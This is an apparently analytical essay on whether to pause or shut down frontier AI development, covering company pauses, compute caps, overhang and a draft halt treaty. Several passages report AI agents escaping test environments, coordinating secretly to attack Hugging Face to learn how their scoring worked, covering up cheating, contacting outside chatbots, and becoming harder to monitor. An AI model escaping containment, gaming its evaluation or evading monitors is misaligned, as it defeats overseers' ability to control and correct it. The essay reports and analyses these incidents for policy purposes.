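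Yudkowsky's thirty-year estimate is a guess by analogy. For most of the six decades he counts, AI researchers had slow computers and little money, whereas alignment researchers today have capable systems to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment, though he doesn't derive his figure either. But the case for an open-ended halt doesn't depend on the thirty-year estimate, because a six-month pause would still be far too short if the work took five years.

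Whether a single builder could doom everyone depends on what AI systems others have. If the strongest systems were under good control, their owners might use them to detect and defeat a weaker one that someone had built carelessly. Amodei counts well-built AI among the best tools for this kind of defence. But the defenders would first have to solve the problem of control, and defence would have to be no harder than attack. If a single builder could doom everyone, that would also be a problem for supporters of a shutdown, because their treaty would have to succeed everywhere for as long as it lasted, a higher standard than nuclear arms control has met.

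### Can developers learn control on weaker systems?

The most important objection is to the idea that developers get only one try. Engineers usually make a dangerous machine safe by testing weaker versions. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and correct a fault while the system is too weak to do irreparable damage, then apply the lesson to the next generation. The first superintelligence would closely resemble many earlier systems, and its developers would already have found most of the faults it shares with them.

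Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too primitive to learn from. They could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight". If he is right, alignment researchers would not have had the models they most needed to study if AI development had been shut down in 2023.

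Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the last step differs from the earlier ones because it produces a system that can escape its developers' control. Earlier systems cannot escape, whatever their motives, so their good behaviour may reflect good motives or merely a lack of opportunity.

Testing provides only limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in 1,000 such trials. That conclusion applies only to situations like those in the trials, and no developer can safely run a trial in which the model has a real chance of taking over. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but the result is informative only if the model cannot distinguish it from a real one.

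This is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but it does not show that gradual learning is useless. If developers understood why models misbehave, and could check a model's internal workings as well as its behavior, they would depend less on trials. Nobody has tested how much that would help with the last step.

Gradual learning also takes time. If AI systems built their successors so quickly that each new generation arrived before anyone understood the previous one, developers would lose most of the intermediate steps they hoped to learn from. Amodei accepts this, which is why he wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He and Yudkowsky agree that uncontrolled acceleration would be extremely dangerous, but they disagree about whether a slower approach would make the last step survivable.

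Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has sketched a plan to keep people in charge of AI. According to thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak would use AI to monitor AI. He would also try to keep well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks that developers will quickly lose control on the present path and that his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, but he knows no good way to set one. The blogger replies that Barak would improve existing techniques bit by bit and hope for the best. That is a little harsh, since gradual improvement has made many other technologies safe. Still, because Barak's plan depends on a cap, it is not an argument for continuing without one.

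### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

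Amodei was alarmed that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents of its own.

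*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article whose two authors claim no special expertise in AI, accepts that the agents broke instructions, communicated secretly and covered up cheating, but sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but Yudkowsky's argument does not require volition in any rich sense. He wrote in TIME that the danger does not depend on whether AI is conscious, only on whether it is very good at finding actions that achieve a result. A program that breaks into another company to learn how a test is scored fits that description fairly well.

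MacCarthy and Beier blame inadequate development and testing procedures, and note that AI experiments also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved were not yet public, so rules that apply only at release would not have prevented the attacks. A pause on new training alone might not have helped either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, which such a pause would not forbid.

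These incidents are good evidence that present methods do not reliably control present agents, at least when hundreds of them work together and their isolation from the internet is faulty. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents did not disable their developer or prevent it from stopping them, and three organisations investigated what had happened, which is necessary for learning gradually from failures. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the discovery that its own agents were probably responsible came on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A week's delay was tolerable with these agents, but it might not be with a system that could copy itself to other computers and hide there.

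OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, became harder to monitor. This undermines the hope of learning control step by step, because developers learn only from failures they can see. If monitoring gets worse as models get more capable, the lessons will become less reliable as mistakes become more harmful. One model does not establish that trend, and better monitoring tools might reverse it. Still, the report is a reason not to assume that methods that work on today's systems will work on their successors.

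Some of the evidence favours gradual learning. In August 2026 Anthropic described a study in which AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do its "alignment homework" ought to make any sensible person panic. The study suggests that AI can do at least some of that homework, and if so the missing science might take much less than thirty years. But people have to identify a failure before they can assign it to an AI, and they need some way to check that the remedy works. They could do neither if a superintelligence concealed its aims.

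AI speeds up capability research as well as safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose that safety research needs another ten years and dangerous systems are five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, safety research still needs five years, but dangerous systems arrive in two and a half. Automated alignment research closes the gap only if it speeds up safety more than capability, or if companies hold capability back.

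### Would Amodei's slowdown be enough?

Several critics said in late 2026 that Amodei's plan to hold back AI capability did not go nearly far enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the proposed waits of 60 to 90 days were too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who does not know where the edge is. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Häggström compared it to slowing the car from 90 km/h to 50, and said the only sensible thing was to stop. After Anthropic announced its own 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 km/h.

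Häggström illustrates how little a 14-day wait would do by supposing that AI needs six more generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. The waits would then total 84 days. Under the law Amodei proposes, each wait would last 60 to 90 days, so six would total 360 to 540 days. That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, so the law is a serious measure by his own estimate. It would gain less time than those totals suggest, because work with the old model could continue during each wait. The difference between 84 and 540 days will not matter to anyone who thinks the science needs decades.

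Westover worries instead about schemes that let a company proceed until outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. He compares this to braking only at the edge of a cliff, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also points out that a company can do harm without releasing anything, since a rival or a foreign state could steal its methods. A pause that begins at the last moment would leave little time to negotiate with other countries. He expects weak safety arguments to pass because companies will be under great pressure to continue, and the companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

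Common Dreams presents this as a criticism of Amodei's plan. It fits his capability thresholds well but fits his waiting period less well, because the waiting period applies whether or not an auditor finds a problem. Westover would start with stronger domestic limits. For example, he suggests forbidding companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, a rule like Amodei's but at least twice as strict. He would use the time to seek an international ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

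Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the company has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden certain state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. If he is right, the slowdown that Congress eventually considers may be weaker than the one Amodei proposes.

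Amodei has defended the short wait as a first step. He says that Anthropic may lengthen it and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The Straits Times reports that delaying the training of its next model let Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a real benefit of a fairly short delay, though fixing such issues is more familiar work than aligning a system smarter than its developers.

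Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

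This last promise depends on Anthropic recognising the danger in time, and Yudkowsky disputes that it can. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or why he expects he would find out if it were not. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. If Amodei said yes, he would disagree with supporters of a shutdown mostly about China and verification. If he said no, he would be relying on his belief that careful developers can control what they build, and he would need to give much better evidence for it.

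## What does a temporary pause achieve?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their frontier work twice in 2026. No government ordered these pauses, and they were shorter and narrower than the one requested in the 2023 letter. They are still the best evidence of what a company can get done in a few weeks.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. RL is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted time to secure its research systems and extend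 its monitoring. It had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking.

Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began to release Astra six days after restarting the run.

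During the pause, OpenAI began to isolate jobs that run untrusted code, so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they should stop the activity.

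On 20 September, only 33 days after OpenAI announced these measures, an agent that should have been training offline contacted a chatbot on the internet and asked for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown failed and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. That was far longer than the 30-minute standard. But the monitoring had raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In July, OpenAI had needed a week to trace the attack to its own agents. The August pause seems to have improved detection considerably, but it did not make the research systems secure.

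OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) quotes Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, who wondered whether OpenAI would find the root cause or make a superficial fix and resume as quickly as possible.

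The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its restricted environments. Some agents escaped to the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

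OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment work instead of restarting the one in which the agent had escaped, because the agent's training had already penalised such behaviour without preventing it. Eleven days were evidently enough to find and repair faulty software, but nobody has shown that they were enough to change what the models try to do.

Outsiders could not confirm all the repairs either. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

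### Anthropic's pauses and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic's first pause followed three incidents in which its models reached real systems on the internet during security tests with faulty network settings. 千龙网 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, suspended non-essential training, and froze some of its RL environments (the sets of tasks, tools and rewards with which a model practises). Anthropic said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so its work on new models had not stopped for long, if at all.

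In the second pause, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Existing models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

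Besides repairing its internal systems, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic assesses whether it would make models less safe or harder to monitor. The pre-training had not begun by early December, and The National reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

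A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which training begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gives the company more credit because it also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Moving researchers is probably a better sign of seriousness than changing a date that outsiders can't see.

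Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

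The condition is hard to meet in the current market. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls six weeks a very substantial delay. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it. The company accepted that delay in November, but since February it has not been obliged to do so in a similar situation.

### What voluntary pauses reveal about compulsory ones

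Both companies stopped frontier work while continuing to serve customers, which answers a common doubt about whether a company can do so without wrecking its business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors approve of delays, since index funds had to buy the shares that day, but investors did not seem to panic.

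The pauses are much weaker evidence about how a legally required pause would work. Each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when it had done enough, so it presumably avoided the stoppages that would have hurt it most. A government would have to impose a pause on companies that thought it unnecessary. It would also have to detect whether any of them had disguised a forbidden training run as several permitted ones, a problem OpenAI did not face when it supervised itself.

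A compulsory pause might also be easier for companies to bear in one respect, because a law would hold back all domestic competitors, though not foreign ones. When OpenAI paused for 11 days in September, its rivals did not, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during that time. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". Neither company's pause tested such tools.

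Pauses of two to six weeks also do not show what would happen after six months. Companies might move staff to other projects, cancel chip orders, or prepare for the end of the pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects developers to prepare if they are confident that a time limit will not be renewed. They could design the next training run, collect data for it and test ideas on small models. A six-month pause would then delay the next model by less than six months.

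### What carries on while large runs are stopped

Factories would keep making chips unless a separate rule stopped them, and companies would keep installing those chips. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for one that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, takes 12 months. A company could therefore start building a data centre on the first day of a six-month pause and finish it before the pause ended.

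Companies would also keep improving and using their existing models. They could do more post-training, connect the models to better tools, run more copies at once, or let each copy work longer on a hard problem. The Sanders-Casar pause would block further post-training, but a delay to pre-training alone would not.

Some of those copies would help with AI research, and METR credits such help with much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A pause on new models doesn't stop that help, but it does keep better models from replacing them, which matters to anyone whose main fear is recursive self-improvement.

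Algorithmic progress is the hardest to stop because it doesn't require large training runs. Finke thinks a limit on training compute would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the size of today's runs, because better data and methods would still produce better models.

### How long does a compute cap hold?

How long a cap on training compute holds back capabilities depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. Suppose that governments cap training at 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. To match a model trained before the cap with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need a training method 50 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 50 / ln g years. The last column of the table gives the level to which governments would have to lower the cap after two years to keep capabilities where they were.

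| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a run at the cap matches 5 × 10²⁶ | Equivalent of a 10²⁵ run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | About 1 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the lowest rate. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in models from 2012 to 2023, which means efficiency grew a little under threefold a year. The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, so a 50-fold gain would take between 2.4 and 6.6 years.

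The sixfold rate comes from a later study by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale. Such estimates depend on the choice of tests and on guesses about training compute, which companies rarely publish.

The 60-fold rate is the most tentative. Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers behind the proposed treaty, suggested it in his 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He considered how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's ability falls, which is the relevant question here. But developers who are catching up can often train on the stronger model's output, so the figure is a weaker guide to how fast anyone could surpass that model.

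A cap might lower any of these rates. Researchers measured them while experiments were getting bigger every year, and some improvements show their value only in large runs, which a cap would rule out. Investors might also lose interest in frontier research, and researchers might use up the easier ideas. A model that matches a larger one on tests may also know fewer facts or do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

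A pause could also speed up efficiency gains. A company that can't train larger models would put its best people to work on efficiency, with many spare chips for experiments below the cap and AI models to help run them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so a government should not count on slower progress.

The uncertainty matters fairly little for a six-month pause. Even at 60-fold a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of about eight in that time, and a run at the cap would still fall well short of 5 × 10²⁶. The uncertainty matters much more over several years. At the highest rate, after two years a single H100 could do the equivalent of today's 10²⁵ run in under three months. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but by then they would need to police individual chips.

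### Compute overhang

One of the main objections to a temporary pause is that it could make AI progress more abrupt. If chips accumulate while nobody may use them for frontier training, creating what researchers call a compute overhang, a company can start a much larger run as soon as the pause ends. Developers would then skip some of the intermediate models that Amodei hopes they will learn from.

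If the compute used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and chips keep accumulating at the same pace during a pause, the largest run possible after a six-month pause would be about 2.2 times (the square root of five) as large as the largest before it. After a two-year pause, it would be 25 times as large.

The fivefold rate is a rounded figure for past growth. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the training compute of top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. That rate gives a 2.1-fold jump for six months. Barnett and colleagues' forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years gives a 1.8-fold jump. The true figure could be even lower if companies ran short of electricity or money. But capability could jump more than compute, because methods also improve. With threefold algorithmic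 progress a year, a training run 2.2 times as large would be equivalent to one almost four times as large.

A six-month pause would create a modest overhang, meaning a larger jump than usual in training compute when the pause ends. If a company starts its largest run once a year, each run already uses about five times as much compute as the last. The pause would stretch one interval to 18 months and raise that multiple to about 11. A jump of that size justifies extra testing, but it only brings the company back to where it would have been without the pause. By the same calculation, Anthropic's six-week delay would make the jump about 20% larger than usual.

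During a pause, companies would use most of their chips to serve customers, and they might order fewer new ones if they could not train larger models. They would be more likely to cut orders during a long pause than during a short one with a known end date, because a company that expects to resume training in six months has good reason to keep buying chips.

Governments could also limit chip production. The quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would prevent the overhang, but they would cost chipmakers a lot of money and require agreement from the few countries that make advanced chips. Negotiating that agreement could easily take longer than a six-month pause.

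Raising the limit gradually is simpler. Finke imagines a series of increases, each depending on a condition, instead of a single date when all restrictions end. Developers would again train intermediate models, and regulators could stop raising the limit if one of them behaved badly. However, the restrictions would last longer. Suppose the limit starts at the size of the largest run before the pause and regulators double it every three months after the pause, while available compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The limit would catch up with available compute nine months after a six-month pause, or three years after a two-year pause. The overhang is therefore a weak argument against starting a short pause, though it is a good reason not to end a long one all at once.

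### Which aims fit into a few months?

Security work is best suited to a temporary pause. OpenAI and Anthropic found and repaired many security faults in weeks, and such repairs last after training resumes. Protecting model weights better also makes any later restriction more useful, because a thief who copied the weights could ignore the restriction.

A few months are also enough to test a finished model more thoroughly, write shared safety protocols or give outside evaluators access. But delaying a model to run poor tests does not make it safer. OpenAI's September escape came after weeks of hardening and testing. Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, had told Axios in August that researchers inside the laboratories considered the problem "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

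Governments could use a pause to start building verification systems, which let each party to an agreement check that the others comply. They could register large data centres, train inspectors and test methods of checking what a cluster is computing. All of this is possible while frontier training continues, but inspection would be easier if the largest runs stopped growing. The results could remain in use after the pause and make the next one easier to enforce. The company pauses contributed little to verification, because outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word.

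Six months would not be enough to solve alignment if the work takes years, let alone the decades Yudkowsky expects. A short pause also can't protect anyone from a model already in use, or hold back capabilities after the pause ends. When OpenAI announced its second pause, it said it might have to pause again as its models became more capable, so it does not treat its pauses as a lasting remedy.

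## What would a full shutdown involve?

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty for a worldwide halt in November 2025. It is one of the few such plans detailed enough to examine article by article, and it includes a commentary on each article and a list of precedents, mostly from arms control. The team calls the treaty's numbers best guesses and expects governments to divide its contents among several agreements.

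### The limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| FLOP in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | With approval | With approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | With approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they limit training compute because it is more practical. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they do not expect a model trained with that much compute and 2025 methods to be dangerous, and because the limit leaves some room for methods to improve. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used three times the limit. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also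 set limits below what countries already had, and required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training mainly concerns models that predate the agreement. Companies have published the weights of many such models, so anyone can download and run them, and no treaty could undo that. But extensive retraining takes a lot of chips, and governments can stop people from using that many.

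The draft does not restrict training runs smaller than 10²² FLOP, because a hobbyist would be unlikely to exceed that by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100 GPUs.

If a training run needed approval, the developer would show inspectors all the training code and data. The run could go ahead only if inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the data centre, agreed in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities. If models of the same size kept getting better across these runs, the technical body would know that methods were improving despite the restrictions on research, and that it should lower the limits.

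The limits apply to single runs, so a developer might try to split one long post-training run into several short ones. Inspectors approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so they could notice splitting there. Below that level, they would have to detect it by monitoring the chips.

### Registering and monitoring chips

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the fast rate the drafters assume, or five years at the more cautious rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. An undeclared cluster within the limit would therefore be a very slow way to break the rules on training.

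People could try to disguise a large cluster as several small ones, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

Governments would have 120 days to find, register and gather these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count broken chips as working ones until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

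The deadline looks optimistic, given how hard the drafters expect the search to be. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, because so many chips need a large building and a lot of power. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To keep the problem from growing, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent chips in large data centres instead, and could require new chips to report their location in order to work.

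Chip factories are easier to watch because there are so few. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. A factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. Even an advanced country would probably need more than ten years to replicate the whole supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It.

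Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

Inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. They would install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check that the results matched. Training currently needs much more traffic between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent a cluster from training large models while still letting it run them. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

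Armies and intelligence agencies also have large data centres, and they are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at these sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might think this unfair.

### Restrictions on research

The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training AI outside monitored facilities, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to forbid. Members could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research, or help anyone elsewhere do it.

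Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is unavoidable here because better methods would gradually make any limit on compute less effective. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the agreement could not contain it.

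Work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. The technical body could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars and safety testing. People could keep using ChatGPT and other existing services.

The drafters hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", which is probably too optimistic about chips. They acknowledge that some processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on improving those processes could affect phones too.

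Each member would have a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers near the restricted fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work so they would not sell their skills.

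### Governance, inspections and violations

The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting reduction in the limit, even if training methods were improving quickly.

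The consensus rule is a bigger problem for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected secret sites. Once the council approves one, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But if the suspected site is in China or the United States, that country has a vote on whether the inspection happens. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft also lets the inspected country approve the inspectors and caps inspections at 20 a year per country.

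The United States and China would each run their own verification effort using their intelligence agencies, and both would receive everything the technical body learns. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These provisions might expose a secret project, but they would not give inspectors access to it.

If anyone trained a model above the limits without authorisation, the coalition would presume they were trying to build superintelligence. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Chips kept in known places would be easier to disable. The draft is less explicit about force than Yudkowsky was in 2023, but it leaves the possibility open. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments explore treating an individual's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

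### Why not something cheaper?

Scher and colleagues consider several milder plans, including delaying a halt until the danger is clearer. They reject this plan because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and because chips will spread to more owners in the meantime. Waiting also risks letting someone finish a dangerous model before the halt begins, and controls on training would then fail.

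Suppose a company finishes a model that can help a terrorist design a pandemic virus, and a ban on training takes effect the next day. The ban would prevent a successor, but the company could still run the model, and so could anyone who stole the weights. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so governments would have to check what people asked the model to do on every cluster capable of running it, including clusters too small to train it. If the model were good at AI research instead, it could find more efficient training methods, and the limits on training would offer less protection every month.

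Barnett and colleagues consider a similar case, in which world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Their plan starts with an emergency response and may then have to limit inference and post-training as well as training. It might even have to cover consumer computers if dangerous models have already spread.

The treaty draft focuses on training because, as of August 2025, no model clearly seemed able to speed up the development of superintelligence by much. That assumption is weaker now that METR estimates AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A coalition that adopted the draft today would probably need controls on inference from the start, which the draft covers in much less detail.

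Existing chips would need to be registered too, although registering only new ones would be cheaper. New chips will soon outnumber them, but the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, and the existing stock is large enough to matter. Voluntary registration would not help much because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues reject licensing on the grounds that regulators know no better than companies how to align a superintelligence. They doubt that defensive technology could replace a halt, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than any defence against them.

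Scher and colleagues also rejected a harsher plan to destroy the chips and close the factories. That would greatly lengthen the breakout time, the period between a country deciding to build superintelligence and succeeding. A country that had to recreate the chip industry first might need a decade or more, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Under the draft, a country that quit would still own working chips and could start training almost immediately. Scher and colleagues accept that risk so that people can keep using AI, though they admit they may not have found the best balance.

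Because the political will for the full agreement is lacking, they propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures that make AI development more transparent and help rival countries trust one another. But they warn that new methods could make the plan ineffective if governments take too long.

### How much of this can governments do already?

In their July 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures for technological readiness. They gave 15 the top grade, which means those measures face no technological hurdle. Another 12 need significant effort, and the remaining eight lack a working prototype. The table gives examples.

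| Task | Ready | Needs significant effort | No prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Track shipments, inspect data centres | Gather chips in declared centres | Have chips report their own location |
| Control production | Spot new factories, shut factories verifiably | Inspect working factories, restrict equipment | Confirm that new chips have built-in controls |
| Control use | Set compute limits, monitor data centres | Define capability thresholds, make inference-only chips | Monitor through the chips themselves, monitor consumer computers |
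| Limit research | Track key researchers | Define forbidden research, monitor researchers' work | None listed |
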